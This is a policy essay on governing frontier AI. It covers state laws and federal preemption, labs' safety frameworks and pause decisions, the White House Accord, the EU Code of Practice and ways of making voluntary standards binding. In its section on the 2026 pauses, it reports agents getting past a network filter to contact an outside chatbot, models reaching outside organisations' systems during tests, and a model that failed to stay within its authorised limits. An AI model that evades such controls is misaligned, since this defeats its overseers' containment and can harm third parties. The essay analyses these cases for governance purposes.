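The Supreme Court applied this principle in *Medellín v. Texas* (2008). An international court had told the United States to review the cases of Mexican prisoners whom police had not informed of their right to consular help. President George W. Bush directed state courts to comply, but Texas refused. The Supreme Court sided with Texas, even though the president was trying to honour a treaty.

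Trump's order has a weaker legal basis because no treaty or statute sets the policy he wants states to follow. Mondaq's *Inside The DOJ's New AI Litigation Task Force* contrasts the order with airline deregulation, in which Congress expressly barred states from regulating fares and routes. The task force must therefore win in court before labs can ignore a state law.

The FCC faces a similar obstacle. In *Mozilla v. FCC* (2019), a federal appeals court rejected the commission's attempt to bar all state rules on net neutrality, because the FCC had no authority of its own over the subject. Congress has not clearly given it power over AI models either. The FTC's theory would hardly affect SB 53, which doesn't regulate the content of AI models' outputs.

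The funding condition could be more effective, because a state might drop a bill to avoid losing money. But Congress decides the terms of federal grants. In 2018 a federal appeals court held that Trump could not withhold grants from cities that limited their help to immigration officers, because Congress had not authorised it. Trump's AI order seems to allow for this problem, since it cuts off broadband money only "to the maximum extent allowed by Federal law". Colorado's Attorney General, Phil Weiser, told MS NOW that he would fight any loss of funds in court (*Justice Department launches "task force" to attack state regulation of AI*).

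Senator Ed Markey, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced a bill to stop agencies from spending money to carry out the order, according to Broadband Breakfast's *DOJ Launches Task Force to Challenge State AI Regulations* (2026).

### The cost of different rules

The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a trade group for technology companies, wants one national standard. Its chief economist, Trevor Wagener, estimated in November 2025 that preempting state AI laws would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035.

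About $561 billion of that is extra tax revenue, not savings on compliance or administration. Wagener assumes that without state laws, companies would adopt AI faster, become more productive and so pay more tax. If preemption increased adoption by half as much as he assumes, the extra revenue might fall to roughly $280 billion. Broadband Breakfast notes that the figure rests on CCIA's own assumptions, not an independent estimate.

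The estimate also concerns state AI laws in general. State legislators introduced 1,134 AI bills in 2025, by CCIA's count, and 131 became law. Most had nothing to do with frontier safety, so the $600 billion figure is very weak evidence of the cost of SB 53 or the RAISE Act.

Matt Schruers, who runs CCIA, pointed out at a panel on 1 December that some online safety laws require companies to check users' ages, while others restrict the personal information they could use to do it. He added that small businesses might withdraw from states where compliance was too hard, as Keith (2026) reported in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*.

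Frontier labs don't yet face that kind of conflict. Lab A could write one framework for all three states, report every serious incident within 72 hours and hire one auditor to satisfy Illinois. The extra forms and fees should be manageable for a company with over $500 million in revenue. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* (2026) says the three states have created "essentially a national framework". Legislators estimate that those states make up about 40% of the US AI market (Dougherty, 2026).

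The states have also tried to reduce duplication. California and New York let officials accept federal incident-reporting rules in place of their own if the federal rules are at least as strict. Illinois would accept federal rules in place of its whole law, but only if they also required similar audits.

The stronger argument for preemption is about what states may do next. The three laws match because New York and Illinois chose to follow California, but the next state may not. New York's office could also add its own requirements. If one large state passed a much stricter law, labs might follow it everywhere, even though people in the other 49 states had no vote on it.

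### The case for keeping state laws

Fiefia, who was on the same panel, called states "laboratories of democracy" because they can try different rules and Congress can copy those that work. He opposes broad preemption and wants states to keep authority over deepfakes, fraud and children's safety. But he would leave catastrophic risks that cross state lines to the federal government. That is a significant concession, because those are the risks his own bill and the three frontier laws address.

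He complains that Congress has not acted. He criticised a proposed three-year preemption of state laws, saying, "Three years is a lifetime in AI." But states can also be slow, and Illinois's audits won't begin until 18 months after the governor signed the law. No state has the federal government's access to classified tests of a model's hacking abilities.

State officials are open to federal regulation. In September, 26 attorneys general from both parties asked Congress for a comprehensive AI framework (Minnesota Attorney General's Office, *Attorney General Ellison calls on Congress to protect Americans*, 2026). But they may reasonably object to losing their own laws before Congress passes a replacement.

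Alan Butler, who directs the Electronic Privacy Information Center, proposed a way to get both consistency and strong rules. Congress would match the best state protections in a national law, and courts would override only state rules that directly conflicted with it. Labs would then have little reason to worry about most state laws, because the federal law would already require as much.

Schruers might still object that a state could later ask for more. That is a real drawback, but preempting the three frontier laws now seems worse. Neither Fiefia nor Butler expected Congress to pass a comprehensive AI law within the next year. If Congress removed the state laws first, California could no longer sue a lab for breaking its own safety framework, and no federal official would have the power to do so.

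## The rules labs write for themselves and the White House Accord

California can sue a lab for breaking its safety framework, but the lab decides what goes into it. Anthropic published the first such framework in September 2023, and OpenAI published its own that December. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, both companies and 14 others, including Google, Meta and xAI, promised to have one.

### How a framework works inside a lab

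A lab identifies a few dangerous abilities, such as hacking. For each one it sets a capability threshold, the level at which a model needs stronger safeguards. It then tests new models against these thresholds.

OpenAI calls its rules the Preparedness Framework. The April 2025 version tracks three abilities: helping people make biological or chemical weapons, hacking, and improving AI itself. Each has a "High" and a "Critical" threshold. A model reaches High in hacking if, for example, it could carry out an entire attack on a reasonably well-defended target. It reaches Critical if it could find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help.

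Suppose Lab A applied these rules to its model that writes working attack code:

1. Staff measure how well the model can hack, and try to make sure that its refusals don't hide what it can do.
2. An internal Safety Advisory Group reviews the results and judges whether the model has reached a threshold.
3. If the model is at High, staff must show before release that its safeguards sufficiently reduce the risk of severe harm. If it is at Critical, they need such safeguards during development too.
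4. The group recommends a decision. The chief executive, or someone he appoints, makes it, and the board can reverse it.

The jailbreak would count against Lab A at step 3, because it shows that a user could access the model's hacking ability. But the framework sets no maximum number of jailbreaks. The chief executive could accept the remaining risk and release the model against the group's advice, unless the board stopped him.

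Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in force since 8 July, has thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, for AI that could sabotage the organisations relying on it, and for AI that automates research. The research threshold is unusually specific. Anthropic will consider it met if its models could replace all of its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if automation has plausibly doubled the pace of AI progress. The company would judge for itself whether the pace had doubled. Once the threshold is met, Anthropic plans, among other things, to keep logs of all critical development work, have AI search them for threats, and publish a report that at least one outside expert reviews.

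Under Anthropic's 2025 policy, the chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer decided whether safeguards were good enough. The board approved changes to the policy after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a group that elects some of Anthropic's directors and has no financial stake in the company. Anthropic says its current governance rules are similar.

Labs change these documents often. Anthropic issued five versions between 24 February and 8 July 2026. In 2025 OpenAI stopped tracking persuasion, which its first framework had treated as a dangerous ability. OpenAI may also relax its safeguards if a rival releases a high-risk model without comparable safeguards. To do so, it must announce the change and judge that the overall risk of severe harm would not meaningfully rise. Axios reported in August 2026 that OpenAI planned to rewrite its safety rules after the attack on Hugging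 Face.

Labs have good reasons to revise their frameworks, since the first ones relied on guesses about models that did not yet exist. But a lab can also revise a rule because it has become expensive to follow, and outsiders will often struggle to tell which reason applies.

State law may not make all of a lab's own rules enforceable. Anthropic addresses laws such as California's SB 53 in separate compliance documents, so a breach of its Responsible Scaling Policy would not necessarily breach the framework that California can enforce.

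### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) described the policy as "a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" unless safeguards kept the risk acceptable. Anthropic promised to pause if it could not put the required safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of ability. Version 3.0, which Anthropic (2026) announced on 24 February, does not include that promise.

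Anthropic's main reason was competition. It argued that if it paused while others carried on with weak safeguards, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and it would lose its ability to do useful safety research. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told *Time* that it "wouldn't actually help anyone for us to stop training AI models", according to Firstpost's *Anthropic no longer bound by its own AI safety pauses*.

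The new policy separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do. One measure that moved to its recommendations for the industry is RAND Security Level 4, a standard of protection against very capable state hackers. Anthropic also publishes safety goals and grades its own progress, but it calls the goals "not hard commitments". It has kept some firmer promises that apply only if it can be confident that other relevant labs are keeping to the same standards.

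The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz replied in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that Anthropic was "basically giving up on hard commitments" and would now release a model whenever it found its own arguments reasonable. He still thought it better for a lab to back away from a promise openly than to break it quietly later. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* notes that Anthropic did not lower any of its existing safeguards.

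Anthropic's argument is serious, but it undermines the reason for making the promise. A lab commits itself in advance because it expects to be tempted when a rival is catching up. An Anthropic board member described the old approach as "tying [ourselves] to the mast", according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. Anthropic released itself from the promise even though it concedes that the situation it fears "has not yet arisen", and it did not need permission from anyone outside the company.

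It had also made a similar promise in Seoul, and no government enforces that one either. The signatories there agreed not to develop or deploy a model at all if they could not keep its risks below their own thresholds.

### The pauses of summer and autumn 2026

Within six months, both Anthropic and OpenAI had paused some of their work anyway, without an agreement or an antitrust waiver.

On 7 August OpenAI said it could not rule out that an unreleased model, GPT-6 Astra, would reach the Critical threshold. According to Reuters, it paused internal work on the model that did not meet stricter controls. On 18 August it announced a two-week pause in part of its reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error. OpenAI explained in *Path to Astra* that it also held back its largest planned training run until 28 August.

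Anthropic had its own accidents, in which its Claude models reached outside organisations' real systems during tests, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*. In a post on 31 August, Anthropic wrote that it had halted external hacking evaluations and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks.

OpenAI paused work again in September, after an agent got past a network filter during training and contacted an outside chatbot. The company ended that training run and said it would "pause all other training, evaluation, and inference with tool-use" for its most capable models, the Press Trust of India reported. It then shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised limits in internal tests, according to Reuters.

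These pauses were short or covered only some of the work, so they don't refute Kaplan, who was talking about a lab that stops training while its rivals race ahead. They do suggest that a lab can stop for a few weeks without falling far behind. OpenAI began releasing Astra on 3 September, six days after it restarted its largest run.

The pauses also show that speed is the best thing about leaving decisions to labs. OpenAI could stop a training run as soon as its staff saw what the agent had done, whereas a federal official would first have had to hear about it. But OpenAI and Anthropic also chose what to stop and when to start again, and no law gave anyone else a say. OpenAI said in September that it would resume when it was confident in its new safeguards, but another lab might become confident much sooner.

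### The text of the Accord

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence was an opportunity to give someone other than the labs a say in the rules. President Trump published the one-page accord on 29 September, the day he met technology executives at the White House. *AISN #83* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) explains that "super intelligence" here just means AI.

Trump signed the accord with six executives: Amodei for Anthropic, Greg Brockman for OpenAI, Sundar Pichai for Google, Mark Zuckerberg for Meta, Elon Musk for xAI, and Jensen Huang for the chipmaker Nvidia. Satya Nadella of Microsoft and Jeff Bezos, the founder of Amazon, attended the meeting but did not sign, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence' accord*.

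The verbs matter in a document this short. The signatories "believe every company is responsible for developing its own technology safely", which leaves the job with each company. They then list four layers of control that companies "should" have:

- **Internal controls.** The company monitors its models during training and use for dangers such as hacking and biological or chemical threats. It also makes sure that models do not break into other systems.
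- **An internal team.** These employees check that the controls work and that someone fixes any problems.
- **An outside auditor or evaluator.** This person or firm independently assesses whether the controls are "operating as intended".
- **A board committee.** Independent directors oversee the controls, receive reports from the teams and auditors, and make sure that the company fixes what they find.

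The signatories say they "will" meet regularly and establish standards, which is the part of the accord most likely to cause antitrust trouble. They make their firmest promise about the controls near the end, where they write that "each of our companies are committed to doing this".

webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026) reported that the document "mandates" the four layers. That is too strong for a voluntary promise. The text has no deadline and no penalty, and it gives no official the job of checking compliance. It also does not set up a common auditor or a single way of testing models, as Business Standard notes, so six companies could hire six auditors who look for different things.

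A more basic omission is that the Accord sets no level of danger at which a company must stop. Lab A could discover its model's hacking ability through the first layer and tell its auditor about the failed test. The auditor could truthfully report that the monitoring had worked as intended. Lab A could then release the model without breaking the Accord, although its directors would have to decide whether the jailbreak was a problem that needed fixing before release.

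The directors' power will vary by company. Zuckerberg controls most of the shareholder votes at Meta, so he could replace the board committee that would oversee him.

Trump called the Accord "morally binding" and "almost like a constitution". But a constitution limits the people in charge, whereas the executives who signed the Accord can abandon it without anyone's permission. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." That slightly understates the third and fourth layers, which go further than some labs had gone before. The signatories also acknowledge that it may "over time" make sense to turn the steps into law.

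### The promises of 2023

Five of the Accord's six signatories, all except xAI, had made promises at the White House before. In July 2023 President Biden's officials announced voluntary commitments from seven companies, including Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Nvidia and seven other companies joined that September.

The earlier list was in some ways more specific. According to the White House's *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies*, the first seven companies agreed to test the security of their systems before release, partly with independent experts. They also promised to publish information about what their systems could do, protect model weights from theft, and work on ways to label AI-generated content. But, like the Accord, the commitments left open who would audit the companies or hold them to account, as AllSides' *Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft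 and other tech firms agree to AI safeguards* (2023) noted.

A year later, *MIT Technology Review* found progress on testing models for weaknesses, cybersecurity, watermarks and research into social risks. It found less progress on publishing what models could do and on giving outsiders a way to report flaws. This pattern fits the labs' commercial interests, since protecting a model's weights protects a lab's most valuable property, while publishing the model's weaknesses may help its rivals.

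After Trump won the 2024 election, a reporter asked all 16 companies that had signed Biden's voluntary AI commitments by then whether they would keep them. Only some said they would, and Anthropic and Microsoft declined to comment, according to FedScoop's *Where Biden's voluntary AI commitments go from here*. FedScoop adds that companies might have done much of this work without the commitments. That makes it hard to credit the White House with the improvements, and the same problem will arise with the Accord, since most of its signatories already had safety teams.

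### What the signatories have done since

For the first two months, the Accord had no timetable. On 3 December the six companies met Trump's AI task force and agreed to one, which the White House announced, as CNA reported:

| Date | What the companies agreed to |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form the internal team, hire an outside auditor, and announce a process for putting internal controls in place |
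| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum standards for internal controls in place |
| 31 January 2027 | "Aim to" have the board committee meet to review compliance |

The announced dates fix one of the Accord's gaps by making it possible to say that a company is late, and journalists will be able to ask in January who its auditor is. But a company that hires an auditor on December 31 will have little audit evidence to show its board a month later, so the first meetings will probably be about plans. The dates also leave open how strict the minimum standards must be, and there is no penalty for missing a date.

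### The Frontier Model Forum and outside evaluators

The signatories could write those standards in their own meetings, but several of them already belong to a group that could do it, the Frontier Model Forum. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Forum in July 2023, five days after the first White House commitments, and Amazon and Meta joined in 2024. It publishes advice on subjects such as testing for dangerous abilities and writing a safety framework. In 2025 its members signed an agreement to share information about threats, weaknesses in their models and worrying new capabilities.

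These warnings are useful, but the Forum is a trade body that its members pay for and control. It does not license models or punish members who ignore its advice, and stricter rules would need the support of the companies that would have to follow them. Microsoft and Amazon belong to the Forum but did not sign the Accord, so the two groups could adopt different standards.

Anthropic's promise to embed outside evaluators would do more to change what happens inside a lab. An evaluator who works in the building could read test results as they arrive, hear staff argue about them and notice when a manager drops an inconvenient test, while an auditor who visits once a year sees mostly what the company has prepared. Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would match Anthropic's promise, the news agency ANI reported in September.

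The bank supervisors in Amodei's comparison have legal authority. A bank can't remove them for asking difficult questions, and their agency can order the bank to change its practices. An embedded evaluator would have only the powers the lab had agreed to. The most important terms are therefore whether the evaluator may publish criticism without the lab's approval and whether the lab can end the arrangement when it dislikes the findings. A lab that gave up control of both would be making a promise that outsiders could check.

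### Who should judge the tests

The labs know things about their models that nobody else does, because their engineers have watched the models misbehave. Those engineers can also devise a new test in days, while Illinois will not begin its audits until 2028. A regulator that ignored the labs' advice would probably write bad rules.

Labs also have a great deal of money at stake. A lab that holds back a model loses sales to its rivals, and many of the employees who advise on the decision own company shares. Labs do sometimes accept the loss, as OpenAI did when it shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, but that decision came after months of public attention to its runaway agents. A lab with a less public problem, such as a disappointing score on a test that outsiders have never heard of, would have less to lose by lowering the pass mark.

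Labs are therefore much better placed to design tests and stop work in an emergency than to judge whether their own safeguards are good enough. Anthropic similarly says in its Responsible Scaling Policy that it would like third parties to decide which labs must make a case for their systems' safety and whether that case is adequate. It suggests that auditors and standards bodies could do this in the short run through voluntary arrangements, but a lab could still leave such an arrangement after a bad result.

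## How a voluntary standard becomes a legal duty, and what stands in the way

A lab can abandon a voluntary audit after a bad result, but not one that the law requires. Many other American industries began with voluntary standards, and Congress, agencies and states later made some of those standards binding, mostly through five methods.

### Writing the standard into law

The most direct method is for a law or agency rule to name a written standard and require companies to follow it, which lawyers call incorporation by reference. For example, ASTM International, a private standards body, publishes a toy safety standard called F963 that was voluntary until 2008. Congress made it mandatory that year, after millions of toys were recalled, many of them for lead paint.

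Congress could require large developers to use a published CAISI method for testing hacking ability. An agency could do this only if a statute already gave it power over the labs' models. A 1995 law requires federal agencies to use private standards where practical, but it doesn't give them power over any new industry.

### Contract terms and safe harbours

A government buyer can put a standard in a contract without waiting for Congress. NIST, for example, publishes security practices for organisations that hold sensitive government data. NIST can't make anyone follow them, but the Pentagon writes them into its contracts. In 2024 Pennsylvania State University agreed to pay $1.25 million to settle claims that it had not met cybersecurity terms in 15 contracts with the Pentagon and NASA. A similar term could require an AI lab to let an outside auditor examine any model it supplies.

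A safe harbour rewards companies for following a standard instead of punishing them for ignoring it. A 2018 Ohio law gives companies a defence against some data-breach lawsuits if their security programmes follow a recognised framework, such as NIST's. A legislature could offer a similar defence to labs that pass an approved audit. But a lab that didn't fear lawsuits would have little reason to seek the audit, and an easy audit would protect careless labs from lawsuits by the people they harmed.

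### A supervised industry body

Congress can also let a private body write the rules under a federal agency's supervision. Stockbrokers must obey the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private organisation that can fine or expel them. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) approves FINRA's rules, can change them and hears appeals against its penalties.

Electricity is a closer comparison for AI because its reliability standards were once voluntary. On 14 August 2003 a blackout cut off power to about 50 million people in the United States and Canada. Investigators found that an Ohio utility had violated several voluntary standards. In 2005 Congress told the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) to certify a private body to write binding standards, and FERC chose the organisation that had written the voluntary ones. Compliance with 83 standards became mandatory in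 June 2007, with penalties of up to $1 million a day. FERC can approve a standard, send it back or order the body to cover a subject, but it doesn't write the standards itself.

The change took almost four years, even though the industry already had detailed standards and had just suffered a disaster. The Frontier Model Forum could try to play the same part for AI labs, but no agency oversees them in the role FERC had.

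### Approved private verifiers

The government can also approve private inspectors and require companies to use one. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration approves laboratories to test electrical equipment, and employers may use many kinds only if an approved laboratory has certified them. The FRONTIER Act's verifiers would work similarly. California's new system under SB 813 also approves verifiers but doesn't require AI labs to hire one.

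Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, raises an obvious difficulty: "Who audits the AI auditors?" The question is a good one, although her company sells accredited AI assurance and could gain business from a law requiring accreditation. Congress answered it for company accounting in 2002, after the Enron scandal, by creating a board that inspects the auditors of public companies and is funded by public companies and brokers. An AI version would need inspectors who understand frontier models, and many people with that knowledge already work for the labs.

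### The EU Code of Practice

The European Union passed a binding AI law first and then tied a voluntary standard to it. The AI Act, adopted in 2024, requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to test them, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and keep the models secure. The Act presumes that a model is in this group if its training took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the threshold in the FRONTIER Act and the state laws. The voluntary standard, the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, describes one way to meet the Act's broad duties.

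The European Commission's AI Office, which supervises these models, appointed 13 independent experts to lead the drafting. More than 1,400 companies, academics, campaigners, copyright holders and governments took part and sent in over 1,600 written submissions, according to the Commission. The Code came out on 10 July 2025. Its chapters on transparency and copyright are for all developers of general-purpose models, while its chapter on safety and security is only for the few that develop the most advanced ones.

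The European Commission's page *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists 21 companies as full signatories, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. xAI signed only the safety chapter. Meta was the only company that said it would not sign any of the Code, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's *The Week in AI Governance*. Meta argued that the Code went far beyond the EU's AI Act. The Commission maintains that the Code creates no new obligations and only helps companies meet existing ones.

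A company that follows the Code has a simple way to show that it complies with the Act, and the Commission focuses on checking whether it keeps to the Code. A company that doesn't sign has the same duties under the Act but must show compliance another way. The European Commission's *General FAQ* tells such companies to report their measures to the AI Office and explain why these are sufficient, for instance through a "gap analysis" that compares them with the Code's. The FAQ also warns that they may receive more requests for information and for access to their models. A signatory can withdraw at any time, but it then loses the simpler way to show compliance.

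In practice, the Code has become the standard of comparison even for companies that rejected it. Meta, for example, can reject the Code and still have to explain how its own measures differ from it. The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information in late August 2026. Mätzler writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the office expected companies either to have signed the Code or to be complying with its three chapters another way.

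Suppose Lab A signs the Code and sells its hacking-capable model in Europe. The safety chapter generally expects signatories to have outside evaluators test such a model, unless, for example, they have searched for qualified ones and found none. If Lab A skips this step without an excuse, the Commission can't fine it just for breaking the Code, but Lab A must show that it met the Act's testing duty anyway. If it can't, the Commission can fine it up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For a lab with a turnover of €20 billion, the maximum would be €600 million.

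The duties took effect on 2 August 2025, but for a year the Commission treated signatories that had not yet carried out every commitment as acting in good faith. It gained its enforcement powers on 2 August 2026. It can now demand documents, run its own evaluations, order corrections and issue fines, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). Models that were on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

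It is too early to know how well this works. Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* explains that the August requests covered subjects such as security and independent outside evaluations. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that the Commission has since asked OpenAI and Anthropic how many incidents they had and what they changed afterwards. It also describes an open letter in which three campaign groups and several researchers complain that the most demanding duties depend on what companies declare about themselves. They want the EU to build the capacity to check claims about computing power and test results.

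Some of the Code's wording is also still unclear. In October 2026, 15 months after the Code came out, the European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) was analysing how companies should divide responsibility for risk among their managers and staff. The Code is also meant to be temporary, since *Article 55* of the AI Act lets developers of the most capable models rely on it until the EU publishes a formal technical standard. Following such a standard gives a company a stronger benefit than following the Code, because regulators must presume that the company complies with the duties the standard covers.

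### No American agency has the AI Office's job

The White House Accord has no law like the AI Act behind it. No US agency has general power to write safety rules for frontier models, so an American code could help companies comply only with the narrower state laws. Congress would have to choose an agency and give it that power, as the FRONTIER Act would. That would require a political bargain over federal preemption and many other issues, which Congress has not reached.

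An agency could instead try to stretch an older law to cover frontier AI, but courts are now less likely to accept its interpretation. *Loper Bright v. Raimondo* (2024) began when herring fishermen challenged a rule that made them pay for observers on their boats. The statute allowed the agency to require observers but did not make clear whether herring boats had to pay for them. Lower courts upheld the rule under *Chevron* (1984), which required judges to accept an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear statute. The Supreme Court overruled *Chevron*, so judges now decide for themselves what such a statute means.

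Embedded evaluators could raise almost the same dispute. If the Commerce Department used a law on industrial surveys to place evaluators in the labs at the labs' expense, it would have to convince a judge that its reading of the law was the best one, not just a reasonable one. It would also have to deal with *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), in which the Supreme Court required clear authorisation from Congress for agency decisions of great economic and political importance.

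Congress can avoid much of this trouble by delegating explicitly. Under *Loper Bright*, a statute can still leave a choice to an agency, for example by telling the Commerce Secretary to define "adequate safeguards" by rule. But legislators would have to agree in advance on which choices to delegate, and a precise list might omit a danger nobody has foreseen.

### Private bodies with public power

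Congress might prefer to let a private body set the standards, because few officials know enough about frontier models, but the Constitution limits how much power it can delegate. In *Carter v. Carter Coal* (1936), the Supreme Court struck down a law that let large coal producers and miners' representatives agree on maximum working hours for the whole industry. The Court called this "legislative delegation in its most obnoxious form" because it gave some companies power over their competitors. A law that made every lab obey whatever the Accord's six signatories decided would have the same defect.

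In 1940 the Supreme Court accepted a revised coal law that let industry boards propose prices, which a government commission could approve, reject or change. It reasoned similarly in *Federal Communications Commission v. Consumers' Research* (2025). The FCC runs a fund that subsidises phone and internet service, and a private company estimates how much money the fund will need. The Court upheld this arrangement 6–3 because the FCC "is, throughout, the final authority" (quoted in Inside Global Tech, *Supreme Court Upholds Constitutionality of the Universal Service Fund*, 2025). Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson wrote separately to question whether the rule against private delegation should exist, according to the law firm Venable (2025).

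Courts disagree about whether a private body that writes rules can also enforce them. In 2020 Congress authorised a private corporation, the Horseracing Integrity and Safety Authority, to write and enforce national rules for thoroughbred racing under the FTC's supervision. The Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi, held the law unconstitutional in 2022. Congress then gave the FTC more power over the Authority's rules. In 2024 the court accepted the Authority's role in making rules but objected that it could enforce the law "without the FTC's say-so".

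After *Consumers' Research*, the Supreme Court sent the case back. The Fifth Circuit (2026) concluded in June that the new precedent made no difference. The Sixth Circuit, which includes Kentucky, has upheld the law twice (TDN, *Sixth Circuit Affirms HISA's Constitutionality A Second Time*). The law firm FBT Gibbons, in *Off to the Races* (2026), expects the dispute to return to the Supreme Court.

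Even FINRA, which is much older, has lost some power. In 2024 the federal appeals court in Washington stopped it from expelling a broker before the SEC could review the decision.

A private AI body would therefore be safest from legal challenge if it only proposed rules and reported violations, while a federal agency adopted the rules and imposed the penalties. The agency would need enough experts to question the private body's proposals. If the agency approved whatever the labs sent, the arrangement might satisfy a court but would add little safety. CAISI could not review much with its small budget.

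### Antitrust suits against standard-setters

A standards body also faces antitrust risk, whether or not it has official powers. Hydrolevel, which sold a device that shut off a boiler when the water ran low, sued the American Society of Mechanical Engineers, whose boiler safety codes most states had by then adopted. An executive at Hydrolevel's main competitor sat on the society's boiler subcommittee. He and his colleagues worked with the subcommittee's chairman on a question to the society, and the chairman drafted a reply that cast doubt on the safety of devices like Hydrolevel's. The competitor's salesmen then used the reply to discourage customers from buying Hydrolevel's device.

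In *American Society of Mechanical Engineers v. Hydrolevel* (1982), the Supreme Court held the society liable for people who abused its name while appearing to act for it, even though it had not approved their scheme. The Court thought the threat of damages would make standards bodies supervise their volunteers. An AI standards body could face the same claim if a Lab A employee on its testing committee issued an unofficial opinion that Lab B's model was unsafe.

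The protection for lobbying may not cover labs' work on a test that a government might later adopt. In *Allied Tube*, steel-conduit makers argued that it covered their work on a fire-safety association's code, since many states routinely turned the code into law. The Court refused to treat the private association as if it were a legislature.

The usual precautions are balanced committees, open meetings, a right of appeal and a rule that members don't judge their competitors' products. They also help a standards body qualify for the limit on damages that Congress passed in 2004. But these procedures are slow, and a committee that tries to satisfy everyone can take years to finish a standard.

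### Tests that cannot yet carry a penalty

A rule also has to specify what will be measured. At the December panel where Fiefia and Butler discussed state laws, Matt Schruers of the technology trade group CCIA said lawmakers should first define what an AI audit would measure and against what standard, Keith reported. He suggested drawing on established bodies such as the International Organization for Standardization (ISO). ISO already has a standard for managing AI, ISO 42001, but certification shows that a company has a suitable management process, not that a particular model is safe.

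Even a simple numerical limit can be hard to apply. Suppose a law forbids the release of any model that succeeds at more than 20% of realistic break-in tasks. Lab A's model succeeds at 9 out of 50, or 18%, so it passes. But with so few tasks, its true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 10% to 31%. The law could require this whole range to fall below 20%, which would allow Lab A's model no more than 4 successes. That would be safer, but it would also block some models whose true rate was under the limit.

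More tasks would narrow the range, but wouldn't show whether the tasks resemble real attacks or whether the testers drew out everything the model can do.

One sensible remedy is to require labs to run a common test and report the results for a year or two before any penalty depends on the score. Officials could then see how much results vary between testers and whether models with bad scores cause trouble. A dangerous model might reach the public during the trial period, which is a reason to combine the trial with an emergency power like the one in the FRONTIER Act.

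### Standards that go out of date

A federal agency that incorporates a standard into a rule generally has to name a particular edition. To adopt a later edition, it must usually make another rule, which can easily take a year. Anthropic issued five versions of its safety policy in less than five months of 2026. If an agency had written the February version into a rule, it might still have been seeking public comments on an update when the fifth version came out.

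Congress avoided this problem for toys. When ASTM revises its toy standard, the new version becomes binding after 180 days unless the Consumer Product Safety Commission decides within 90 days that the revision doesn't improve safety. The same method could keep an AI test up to date. But it would let a private body change the law unless an agency objected in time, and the courts that are suspicious of the horse-racing authority might object to that too.

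The EU will review its Code at least every two years and then invite signatories to sign the new version. This avoids binding a company to wording it never accepted. It also lets companies refuse the improvements, although they would still have to comply with the Act.

### The influence of the largest labs

Most of the people who know how to write a good test work for companies that would have to pass it. Even when acting in good faith, they will naturally find their own methods reasonable. A test that costs $5 million to run could ruin a start-up but would hardly affect OpenAI. If a test is built around one lab's safeguards, a rival with different but equally good safeguards could fail it.

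The EU reduced this risk by having independent experts write the Code. Labs that signed it can still influence how the AI Office applies it, through a dedicated taskforce that the office chairs. The Accord has no comparable protection, because it doesn't include smaller companies, customers or independent researchers in its signatories' meetings.

An American standards body could reserve seats for outsiders, pay them for their time and publish its drafts for comment. A federal agency could then make the final choice. This would cost money and slow the work, and it might not produce real independence, because outside researchers often need the labs' permission to study the models. Congress could spare small developers by limiting the rules to the largest labs, but small developers can also build dangerous models.

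### A binding version of the auditor promise

The Accord's signatories said companies should have an independent outside auditor or evaluator check their controls. National Law Review's *Trump's AI Accord* calls this the document's most interesting feature but notes that the Accord doesn't identify the auditors or set technical standards for what they must test.

A statute would have to settle those points and several others. The table shows one possible version, with the Commerce Department as the regulator.

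| Term | The Accord | A binding version |
|---|---|---|
| Who is covered | Six signatories, who say every frontier developer should have controls | Every developer that has trained a model with more than 10^26 operations and had over $500 million in revenue the previous year |
| Independence | "Independent", without a definition | The lab chooses from a list the department approves. The auditor owns no stake in the lab, sells it nothing else and serves at most three years. The lab cannot dismiss it early without the department's consent |
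| Access | Not specified | Unredacted test records, relevant staff, and the model with and without its safeguards |
| Criteria | Whether controls work as intended | The same, and whether safeguards meet a test that the department has adopted by rule |
| Timing | None in the text; the December timetable sets 31 December for hiring an auditor | Before each major release and once a year; the auditor has 30 days |
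| Reporting | To a committee of the lab's board | The full report goes to the board and the department on the same day; the public gets a summary within 30 days |
| Consequence | The board committee makes sure the company fixes problems | The department has 10 days to bar the release. A lab that disobeys owes up to $1 million a day, and it can challenge the decision in court |

The thresholds in the first row match those in the state laws, so a lab would not have to work out another definition. The three-year limit makes an auditor less likely to go easy on a lab to keep its business. But a new team regularly has to learn how the lab works, which wastes time and money.

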